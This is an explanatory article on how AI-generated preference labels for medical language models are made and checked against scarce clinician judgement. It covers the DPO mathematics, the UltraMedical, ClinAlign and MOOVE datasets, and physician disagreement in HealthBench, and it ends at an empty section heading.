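# Validating AI-generated preference data for medical language models when clinicians are scarce

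## What preference data are and why clinicians cannot label enough of them

Preference data are records of which of two answers to the same question is better. Developers use them late in a language model's training, after it has learned from a large body of text, to steer it towards the kind of answer people want. Clinicians are the obvious judges of answers to medical questions, but they are few and expensive, so developers often have other language models judge the answers.

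A patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. One answer is warm and well organised. It explains how ibuprofen reduces inflammation, gives the usual dose and advises taking it with food, but omits that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The other answer says in three flat sentences that the patient shouldn't add ibuprofen unless their doctor has agreed to it, because they could bleed; that paracetamol at normal doses is usually safer; and that they should ask their pharmacist first. The question and its two answers form a preference pair, and a preference label records which answer is better. A pharmacist would choose the second answer in seconds. Someone without clinical training who judges by tone and thoroughness could easily choose the first, and so could a language model.

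### How a pair trains a model

A label records only that one answer beat another. To get from many such records to a score, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

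$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

A reward model learns to produce these scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which is to add a layer that outputs a single number to a language model, then train the model to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ across the data, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. This loss is calculated the same way whether a label is correct or mistaken. For example, a reward model might already score the plain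 warfarin answer 2 points higher than the fluent one. If the label agrees, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If the fluent answer misled the labeller, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises the fluent answer's score and lowers the safe one's.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty, whose strength developers set with a number called $\beta$, keeps the language model from changing too much from its original version. The penalty is needed partly because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from.

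Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. With the penalty in place, the ideal end product has a known form: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and the old probability, plus a term that depends only on the question. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between answers to the same question, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

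$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \quad \text{where} \quad s = \beta \log \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $p_0$ is the probability that the frozen starting model assigns to it, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected answers as before. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to the label. This weighting is sensible when the label is right, but if the label is wrong and the model had ranked the pair correctly, it makes the update in the wrong direction larger.

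### Labels from models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the original version of this recipe, people supply the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of those people with a model. They wanted to make an assistant less harmful without having people label harmful answers, so they wrote 16 short principles, one of which opens with the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" For each pair of answers, they gave a language model a randomly chosen principle and used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as a soft label (80/20, say, instead of a win for one answer). They then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline stayed the same. This version is called reinforcement learning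 from AI feedback.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison probably makes the AI labels look somewhat better than they are. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers in the final test to mark down evasive answers, but the human training labels came from an earlier period, when the instructions likely rewarded evasion.

A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained models on human labels and on AI labels for the same tasks, then asked people which answers they preferred. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two trained models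 directly, their preferences did not differ detectably from an even split on either task. The model trained on AI labels did better on harmlessness, giving harmless answers 88% of the time against 76% for the model trained on human labels.

This is good evidence that AI labels can work for everyday tasks. It applies less well to medicine, because the final judges were lay readers, and anyone can compare a summary with the post it summarises. A lay rater, like a patient, cannot see that the fluent answer about ibuprofen is missing a warning. Lee and colleagues also found that reward models trained on AI labels matched human preferences less often than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries), even though the final models tied. So less accurate labels do not always produce a worse final model, at least where the remaining errors are harmless.

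Medical developers adopted the method anyway. For *UltraMedical* (2024), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 score eight answers to each of about 100,000 medical questions and tasks. Eight answers make up to 28 pairs, and roughly 1.8 million pairs remained after ties were dropped. The whole dataset, including writing the questions and answers, cost about $20,000, or about a cent per pair. Three people with at least three years of biomedical research experience checked 1,000 of the pairs and kept 777.

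### How many labels training uses, and what a clinician's label costs

According to Bai and colleagues, human-feedback training usually takes tens of thousands of labels or more. Public collections are often larger. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a mixture of eight datasets, ranging from about 7,000 to 340,000 samples, for a total of about 800,000. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained on 26 million of them. People verified only a small portion, and language models and reward models handled the rest.

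Narrow tasks need far less preference data. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues applied DPO to four clinical tasks with fewer than 5,000 training examples each. For one task, a single physician sorted 2,400 patient messages by urgency and by who should reply. After DPO on 1,300 of those messages, one model's F1 score for choosing the right responder rose from 0.58 to 0.74 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A hospital that wants a message sorter can therefore have one physician label all the training data. But a message sorter chooses from a short list of outputs, while an assistant that answers whatever patients ask has to learn from pairs covering most of medicine, which is more than clinicians can label.

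Clinicians cannot label enough preference data partly because their time is expensive. In autumn 2026, Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade material for AI laboratories, offered $115 to $150 an hour in its *Physician (Generalist)* listing. Its broader *Physician* listing, which also covers nurses, pharmacists and laboratory staff, offered $60 to $180. The average across all of the firm's experts, including lawyers and bankers, was $86, according to Fortune (2026). Physicians themselves report higher pay, with a median of $170 in Mozibox's *AI Tutoring Compensation*, although from only 23 responses. Pay has not obviously fallen, since Mercor's *Medical Expert* listing offered $130 to $150 about a year earlier, plus a bonus for top performers.

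Five minutes is a reasonable guess for how long a physician needs to read two answers and look up a doubtful dose. At $130 an hour, each pair would then cost about $11, close to the $9.17 per assessment that Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) paid expert raters in Rwanda in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. If the five-minute guess is right, labelling 100,000 pairs would cost about $1.1 million and take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work for one physician. Having three physicians label each pair, as a developer would want wherever opinions differ, would triple both the cost and the hours. Labelling the 26 million pairs of Liu and colleagues just once would take more than a thousand physician-years.

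Non-expert labels cost much less than clinicians' labels, and AI labels cost less again. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label on a Reddit summary and $0.06 for an AI one, and noted that they had not priced in experts. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a crowdworker's pair at $1.30 and a synthetic pair at one to two cents, including the cost of writing the answers. At every matched budget up to $1,000, models trained on synthetic data did as well as or better than models trained on human data. When they raised the human budget to $13,000, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of three models on helpfulness and for none on summarisation. These results call for some caution because a language model judged the outputs. Still, a human pair in that study cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, and with physicians in place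 of crowdworkers the ratio would be nearer 1,000 to 1.

OpenAI has come closest to paying for enough clinician feedback. The health-technology news site HTN reported that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries worked on ChatGPT Health, the company's product for health questions, and gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times, or about 2,300 times per physician. A company spokesperson told Becker's (*The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*) that many of the same people had worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, so the largest projects seem to draw on overlapping pools of physicians.

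The OpenAI figure shows that a handful of companies can obtain hundreds of thousands of clinician judgements. Even these companies still face a shortage, because labels become outdated. Lee and colleagues describe how a reward model learns from the answers of an early version of the model, then scores less dependably as training changes those answers. The new answers need new labels. Checking a product in use is even harder. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked a model one question per working day, expert review of the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate the researchers had paid.

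### Measuring agreement

Developers who want to use AI labels usually defend them by showing that they match human labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose a grader checks answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that an answer either meets or doesn't, such as "warns about bleeding". If physicians find that answers meet 77% of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion "met" without reading the answers will agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

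Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned marks at random while keeping their own overall rate of "met". The lazy grader marks "met" 100% of the time and the physicians 77%, so $p_e$ is $1 \times 0.77 + 0 \times 0.23 = 0.77$. Observed agreement is also 0.77, so $p_o - p_e$ is zero and kappa is 0, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

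Raw agreement and kappa can even rank pairs of raters in opposite orders. On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues found that two AI judges agreed with each other 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, while two human annotators agreed only 80% of the time but had a kappa of 0.58. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 71% for the AI judges and 52% for the humans, presumably because one side usually won in the comparisons the AI judges saw. The human figures rest on 50 comparisons, so the 80% could be off by about ten points either way. When preference pairs are in random order, the first answer wins about half the time, so chance agreement is near 50% and kappa is about twice the agreement minus one. Lee and colleagues reported 78% agreement with human labels for their best summary labeller, which would be a kappa of about 0.56 on that basis, and they had kept only pairs on which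 the human rater was confident.

Kappa counts every disagreement equally, a limitation that matters more in medicine than in summaries of Reddit posts. An AI judge could match physicians on nineteen pairs in twenty and have an excellent kappa, even if all its errors involved preferring answers that leave out a drug interaction. A model trained on its labels would learn to treat warnings about warfarin interactions as optional, and collecting more labels from the same judge would reinforce that error.

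*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the AI's probability as a proxy for the human one, and discusses how well the two match and how the proxy's bias affects the model trained on it. Both assume there is a human preference to match. In medicine, that preference takes work to establish because clinicians disagree with one another, sometimes for good reasons. This raises the question of what a developer must show before using an AI label in place of a clinician's.

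## How AI-generated medical preferences are made

The evidence a developer must provide depends on who judged the answers. At one extreme, a language model scores every answer, and people with medical training look at a small sample afterwards. At the other, clinicians write the questions and judge the answers that a model generates. In between, clinicians correct a model's work or approve general rules that a model then applies to questions no clinician has seen.

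### Models that label without clinicians

UltraMedical, the dataset of roughly 1.8 million pairs, has the simplest design. Zhang and colleagues took questions from medical exams, research abstracts and online consultations, and had eight models, including GPT-4, answer each one. They then gave GPT-4 all eight answers together, with a reference answer where one existed, and told it to score each answer from 1 to 5 and rank them.

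The wording of that scale matters a great deal because the scale alone determines the label. The top score goes to an answer that is accurate, in-depth, logically structured, and "engaging, insightful, and impeccably written". The ranking depends on clear logic, rich information and natural language. None of the five levels mentions danger to the patient. GPT-4 could still mark down the fluent warfarin answer as incomplete, but it would have to identify the missing interaction without being told to look for it, while the instructions emphasise the qualities in which that answer is better.

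GPT-4 also judged its own answers. Because models may favour their own writing, Zhang and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge, but this is a weak safeguard if the two versions have similar biases. For DPO, they kept one pair per question, matching the top-ranked answer with a random other one, and chose GPT-4's answer when it tied for first. In the resulting pairs, GPT-4's answers beat those of each other model between 77% and 94% of the time. GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the eight models, so a large lead isn't suspicious in itself, but the labels can't show how much of that lead came from better answers.

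The human reviewers saw only the 1,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing, and nobody corrected the training labels. Reviewers could read GPT-4's explanation, which may have biased them towards its choice. Even so, they overruled GPT-4 on 163 of the 777 pairs that were kept, or 21%. The rate could be higher or lower in the training data, since Zhang and colleagues picked many of the test pairs for being easy, hard or equal in length.

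The reward model trained on GPT-4's labels and some general-purpose data still agreed with the reviewers on 77% of the pairs where they had overruled GPT-4. One explanation is that many of GPT-4's mistakes were one-offs, which training averaged out. Training would not average out systematic errors, which recur in the same way on the same kind of case.

Consultations are harder to label than single answers, because a doctor's best next reply is often a question. In *Exploring LLM-based Data Annotation Strategies for Medical Dialogue Preference Alignment*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of labelling 4,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, a doctor in an online consultation wrote one reply and ChatGPT wrote the other.

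The baseline was direct ranking, in which GPT-4 picked the better reply. The next method used rules that experts had set out as a flowchart of an outpatient visit. GPT-4 scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each rule, and a formula then weighted the scores by their order in the flowchart. If a reply skips a step, every later step that depends on it keeps a tenth of its weight. For example, a diagnosis that fully meets its own rule scores 0.2 instead of 2 if the symptom questions before it are missing. Breaking a constraint reduces the weight much less, to 0.8 of its original value.

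The last method used no experts and gave GPT-4 three roles. As planner, it wrote a consultation plan for each patient and derived a goal for the next reply. As ranker, it chose the reply that better met the goal, but it judged about 60% of pairs to be ties, usually because neither reply followed the plan. As "rethinker", it wrote a third reply for each tied pair, which counted as better than both originals. Direct ranking then determined the order of the original two, so each tie produced three labelled pairs.

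Dou and colleagues attribute the ties to real doctors skipping steps to save time. They favoured the planner's approach because they considered thorough checking safer. That view is defensible, but it is a clinical judgement about how doctors should work, and this design uses a language model's plan to decide it.

Dou and colleagues compared the methods by training the same model on each set of labels and having it interview 72 simulated patients. GPT-4 played the patients, using scripts from a textbook on examining medical students, and people scored the transcripts by hand against checklists. Before preference training, the model drew out 10.8% of the key symptoms and reached 39.1% of the diagnoses. Training on the direct-ranking labels raised the diagnosis score to 44.2% but lowered the symptom score to 6.6%. The model drew out 24.1% of symptoms and reached 56.7% of diagnoses after training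 on the expert-rule labels, and 32.1% and 67.5% after training on the three-role labels.

The drop in symptoms collected under direct ranking is the most useful result here. GPT-4 tended to prefer ChatGPT's replies, which answered the patient without asking questions, and the model trained on those labels asked fewer questions, which is a clinical fault. The three-role method's lead over the expert rules is less certain because it is 11 points on only about 120 diagnoses, although a second starting model showed a 9-point lead on the same cases. GPT-4 also served as both labeller and patient, so the trained model may have learned partly to suit GPT-4.

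Sending clinicians only the cases on which a model is unsure saves a lot of their time. *MentalHospital* (2026), a virtual environment for testing models on psychiatric consultations, uses this method to train its AI evaluator. When the evaluator has low confidence, a clinician sees the consultation with five candidate evaluations, each with a rating and a rationale, and picks the one that fits best. The choice becomes preference data for the evaluator. However, the clinician never sees the evaluator's confident mistakes, so this method would not correct an evaluator that confidently dismissed drug interactions.

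### Rubrics that clinicians correct

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the Chinese company Ant Group, involves clinicians at more points in the process than any of these. It began with 103,575 questions from public preference collections, mostly ones that people had typed into chatbots. Each came with two answers and a label from an ordinary user. GPT-5.1 picked out the medical questions, which left 7,034 pairs.

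Three physicians then labelled every pair independently. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. Kappa between any two physicians ranged from 0.42 to 0.51 and was 0.47 overall. Each physician matched the original user's label on 60% to 64% of pairs.

If physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, two physicians agreed on about 70% of pairs on average. A physician was therefore only six to ten points more likely to agree with another physician than with an anonymous user. Lyu and colleagues attribute that gap to systematic differences between clinical and lay preferences, which is plausible, but physicians differed from one another nearly as much as they differed from users.

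The reported kappa of 0.47 also looks too high. With only two options, chance agreement is at least 50%, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of at most 0.40. A kappa of 0.47 would be possible if physicians could also call a tie, as users can in Chatbot Arena, one of the sources, but Lyu and colleagues don't describe the options. Agreement is still moderate overall, but the discrepancy matters when comparing this kappa with another study's.

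The majority vote became the consensus label, so about 3,150 pairs on which one of three physicians had dissented looked as settled as the unanimous ones.

GPT-5.1 received each question, both answers and the consensus label, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that a good answer should meet. One physician reviewed the draft, flagging wrong criteria, clarifying vague ones and adding missing ones. Another physician then audited the changes. If both agreed, the rubric was approved. Otherwise, it went through another round of review. Three-quarters of the rubrics (5,297) passed in the first round, 1,083 in the second and 654 in the third, for an average of 1.34 rounds. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each approved rubric in a standard format.

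Physicians approved every rubric within three loops, even though the same pool of physicians had disagreed on 45% of the underlying pairs. Physicians may find it easier to agree on what a good answer should contain than on which of two flawed answers is better. They may also find it easier to accept a fluent draft than to object to it, an effect known as anchoring.

During training, the language model writes eight answers to a question, another model (Qwen3-32B) marks each answer against the rubric, and reinforcement learning favours the answers with higher marks. The physicians' preferences therefore affect training only indirectly, through the criteria GPT-5.1 derives from them and Qwen3-32B's decisions about whether an answer meets those criteria. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because it matched GPT-4.1's marks on 87.6% of 11,446 rubric judgements. That figure measures agreement between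 the two models, not agreement with physicians.

### Rubrics from general principles

Correcting rubrics one at a time is slow, so Lyu and colleagues looked for recurring patterns. They sorted the rubrics by four features of the question: how urgent it is, how much is uncertain, whether the person asking is a professional, and which of 21 tasks it involves, such as medication safety or interpreting tests. Within each category, software grouped similar criteria and GPT-5.1 summarised each group in a sentence, reducing about 60 criteria to one, for up to three rounds. Physicians then edited the remaining summaries until they agreed on 119 principles. One principle, for questions where an emergency is possible, calls for "calm, non-alarmist language" and clear steps for when and where to seek care.

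Physicians also added a category for questions about operations and recovery, which patients often asked but GPT-5.1's early groupings had under-represented.

For a new question, GPT-5.1 assigns the categories, collects the matching principles (22.9 on average) and turns them into a rubric. Lyu and colleagues did this for 16,872 more questions from the UltraMedical collection, for which no physician had to label a pair or check a rubric.

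In the warfarin question, this design relies on GPT-5.1 for the pharmacology. A principle about medication safety might require an answer to cover interactions with the patient's other drugs, but GPT-5.1 has to write the specific criterion, such as "warns that ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding". If it can't supply this interaction, the rubric will omit the most important point and fail to catch a fluent but dangerous answer, even though physicians approved the principle behind it. Summarising adds to this risk, because a requirement that appears in only one or two of the original rubrics is unlikely to remain after a reduction of 60 to 1.

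To compare the kinds of rubric, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on each. The main test was HealthBench-Hard, the harder part of OpenAI's HealthBench. The safety and reasoning scores come from LLMEval-Med, a test built from patient records and expert-designed scenarios.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Safety and ethics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
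| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.1 drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 39.2 |
| Corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 46.1 |
| From principles, same 7,034 questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| From principles, plus 16,872 questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 44.7 |

Training on uncorrected draft rubrics raised the model's HealthBench-Hard score by 16.0 points, and training on physician-corrected rubrics raised it by 17.7. The corrections therefore added 1.7 points on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 4.1 on HealthBench overall and 6.9 on reasoning. On safety and ethics, the model trained on corrected rubrics scored 3.6 points lower than the one trained on drafts. Lyu and colleagues say the physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour such as triage more consistent, but their safety scores don't support that. They report a single figure for each setup with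 no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Correcting the drafts added fairly little on HealthBench-Hard, but the results don't show how much the 21,102 physician labels added. GPT-5.1 wrote the drafts knowing which answer the physicians preferred, so even the uncorrected drafts contained physician input. To measure what the labels added, Lyu and colleagues would also have needed to train a model on drafts written from the users' labels, or from no labels at all, which they didn't do.

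The rubrics from principles did about as well as the corrected ones on the same questions. Lyu and colleagues think this is because principles combine requirements from many similar questions, so each rubric is more comprehensive. HealthBench scores may also depend more on the general habits that principles capture, such as saying when to seek urgent care, than on rare specific facts.

Adding questions helped on every measure in the table. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of computation, the model also did better when trained on more distinct questions than when trained with more passes over fewer questions. These results are the best argument for principles, because principles let a developer cover many more questions without more physician time.

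With the full set of questions, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, improved from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard. It scored higher than OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025 (31.6%), and slightly lower than Baichuan-M2, a specialised medical model of similar size (34.7%).

### What "physician-verified" means

Lyu and colleagues describe their 7,034 examples as "physician-verified". The 111 physicians reportedly worked 632.2 hours in total, an average of 5.4 minutes per example. They were paid $24 an hour, less than a fifth of the $130 that Mercor has offered physicians. The total was $15,172.80, or $2.16 per example.

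Three physicians labelled each pair and at least two reviewed its rubric. If the 5.4 minutes per pair covers all of this work, each label or review took an average of 65 seconds, assuming two reviews per pair and 35,170 labels and reviews in total. If both reviewers looked again in every repeat loop, the total rises to about 39,950 and the average falls to 57 seconds.

This depends on which work the hours include, which the paper doesn't make clear. It gives a single total for "these activities" at the end of a paragraph about the physicians and their rubric revisions, after the labelling and review steps. The total seems to cover both labelling and review. If it covers only the rubric reviews, each review took about two minutes, and the labelling time is missing from both the hours and the cost. Either way, the total probably excludes the work on principles, which comes later in the paper.

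Even two minutes is short for a reviewer who has to take in the question, two answers and up to 20 criteria. Two answers of 300 words each would take about two and a half minutes just to read at an ordinary pace. Some pairs must have taken much less time than average, and a physician who had already labelled a pair could review its rubric faster. An experienced physician can often spot a dangerous answer in a minute, but can rarely look up a dose or check a guideline in that time. If physicians did that for some pairs, they had even less time for the others.

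"Physician-verified" means that at least two of three physicians preferred one answer, and that two physicians accepted a rubric drafted by a model. The UltraMedical training labels received considerably less review. The phrase doesn't mean that anyone checked the medical claims against a source. It also doesn't apply to the whole training set behind the 33.4% result, because at least 16,872 of its 23,906 rubrics (71%) came from GPT-5.1 without a physician reading them.

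### Clinicians who write the cases

Clinicians do nearly all of the judging in MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a project in Lausanne whose platform lets them pose cases to medical models and assess the answers. According to CHUV, the city's university hospital, 241 clinicians from 22 specialties wrote more than 3,700 realistic cases and contributed over 12,500 evaluations. The hospital used this data to train and assess a 70-billion-parameter model, Llama-3.1 Meditron-3-CHUV. It reports that the model improved on its starting version across 11 dimensions, including safety and clarity, and performed comparably to leading commercial systems.

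Carra's (2026) slide presentation of the work, *Keeping humans in the loop*, gave somewhat lower counts of 231 experts, 3,394 cases and over 10,000 evaluations, perhaps from an earlier stage of collection. It listed the study as still under review.

These preferences are not AI-generated, but they show what the other designs are meant to replace. The workload was manageable for a large hospital. On average, each clinician wrote about 15 cases and gave 52 evaluations. At five minutes each, the evaluations would take a little over four hours, plus the time to write the cases. The questions also come from people who know which situations are difficult in practice, whereas *ClinAlign* and UltraMedical depend on what was available in public collections.

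In MOOVE, clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote each one. They also rate answers on several criteria from −2 to +2, where a negative score means the content is unsafe, misleading or inadequate. Unlike a preference label, these ratings can show that both answers are bad. If both omit a bleeding risk, a clinician will still prefer one of them, and the label will look the same as if one answer were good and the other bad. The Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish these cases either, because it uses only the difference between the scores it assigns to the two answers.

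*I Can't Believe It's Not Safer* covers 18,685 choices by 736 clinicians among answers from 13 models on the wider MOOVE platform. In it, models that clinicians often preferred could still have clinically meaningful faults at a substantial rate. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, extended the count to 26,804 choices and concluded that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. An AI judge could therefore reproduce clinicians' choices perfectly and still provide little assurance that the preferred answers are safe. Developers who want that assurance have to collect safety ratings as well as preferences.

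An AI judge called Auto-MOOVE supplied new judgements for a newer family of Meditron models. EPFLiGHT, the Lausanne laboratory behind the models, reports on its project page *Fully Open Meditron* that the judge preferred each one to the model it was built on. Checking such a judge against clinicians depends on the clinicians judging consistently, which can't be assumed. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) had several experts assess Meditron-3 for use in intensive care and found only fair agreement among them.

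## How far clinicians agree when they judge AI answers

Klug and colleagues had only a few experts to compare. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, provides a much larger record of physicians grading the same AI answers.

### HealthBench's physician grades

HealthBench grades answers against rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians took part in HealthBench and that the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations contain 48,562 criteria. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" recur across many, including one about referring people to emergency care. To check whether a language model could grade as physicians do, Arora and colleagues had physicians apply these 34 criteria. The 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion, which the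 physician marked "met" or "not met".

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the same judgements in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so they agreed on 77.5%, which is above OpenAI's range. That range most likely refers to macro-F1, which Borgohain and Mariathas put at 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. Macro-F1 is the average of separate agreement scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer mark counts as much as the more common one.

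Physicians marked "met" 77% of the time. If two physicians who each mark "met" at that rate disagree on 22.5% of cases, the second will agree with about 85% of the first's "met" marks but only about 51% of the "not met" marks, for a kappa of roughly 0.36. A "not met" would record a fault such as a missing bleeding warning, so a developer who relies on one physician should expect a second to reject about half of the faults the first reports.

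### Where the disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of marks among its possible causes. Each "met" counts as 1 and each "not met" as 0. Part of the spread arises because some physicians are more lenient than others, and part because some criteria are harder to meet. The remainder is the spread that these two causes don't explain.

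Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the spread, differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was explained by neither. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average marks "met" about 7 percentage points more often, while a criterion one standard deviation easier than average is marked "met" about 17 points more often. Dropping the harshest and most lenient graders would therefore reduce disagreement very little. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

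Rewriting the criteria probably wouldn't reduce disagreement much either. The criterion has a fair influence on whether an answer passes, but explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several kinds of unwanted variation in professional judgement. Level noise is a difference in overall strictness between people. Pattern noise is a person's own reaction to a particular case, as when a physician who once treated a bad warfarin bleed is unusually hard on answers about painkillers. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgement of the same case from day to day. Level noise largely cancels out of a preference label, because a strict physician marks both answers down, but pattern noise and occasion noise don't.

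Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise by attributing the whole 81.8% remainder to pattern and occasion noise. Their model has no term for answer quality, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that physicians agree about. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction. If two graders disagree on 22% of cases, the variance within cases is half of that, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. After subtracting the part due to leniency, pattern and occasion noise make up about 58% of the total variance, and real differences between answers make up roughly another 23%.

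Nobody can say how that 58% divides between pattern and occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Occasion noise can be large in other medical work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their first reading only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion noise might account for 20% to 40% of their remainder, but reading slides is a different task, so their estimate is little more than a guess.

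Occasion noise may also be systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether conditions during labelling shift raters' judgements in a consistent direction. If tired physicians tend to choose the shorter answer, for example, a long session would bias a batch of labels towards shorter answers.

### What makes disagreement more likely

Physicians agreed most about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad, and disagreed most about middling ones. They disagreed on 1.9% of cases for answers with an average pass rate above 94%, and on 38.5% for answers below 50%, a group that includes many middling ones. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since an average near 50% allows more disagreement than one near 100%. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality measure, the relationship remained, but quality explained only about 3% of the variation.

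How often physicians agree depends partly on which answers they see. Almost any panel will look reliable on a mix of excellent and terrible answers. Agreement will probably fall as models improve and the two answers in a pair become more alike.

Missing information also made disagreement more likely. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee but doesn't mention their other medicines, and the AI suggests the usual dose. One physician may imagine a healthy runner and accept the answer, while another may imagine a 75-year-old on warfarin and mark it as unsafe.

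In a separate exercise, physicians sorted 711 HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguous, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty. This makes sense because physicians can agree that the evidence is weak and that a good answer should mention this.

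A developer with a high disagreement rate should therefore check whether the questions are complete before paying for more graders. This won't remove most of the disagreement, since the kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation. The reported comparison also doesn't adjust for which criterion the physicians were applying. Criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement rate of any group, at 30.0%, so some of the gap may exist because it is hard to judge whether an answer should have asked for more details.

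Medical specialty and features of the text barely predicted disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one, so 0.5 is chance. Simple features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion gave 0.58, and embeddings, which represent the meaning of the full text as numbers, gave 0.485. No specialty differed reliably from any other. Physicians also didn't agree more within their own specialty, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

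Developers can't use these features to pick out the disputed cases in advance, so they have to pay a second physician to find them. A capable language model might predict disagreement better than these simple methods.

The HealthBench data are also limited because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders, so most disagreements are one against one, with no majority to show which view is unusual. The grades also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, which leaves out criteria written for a specific conversation. Those made up 85% of the criteria when *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews.

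### How agreement changes with the task

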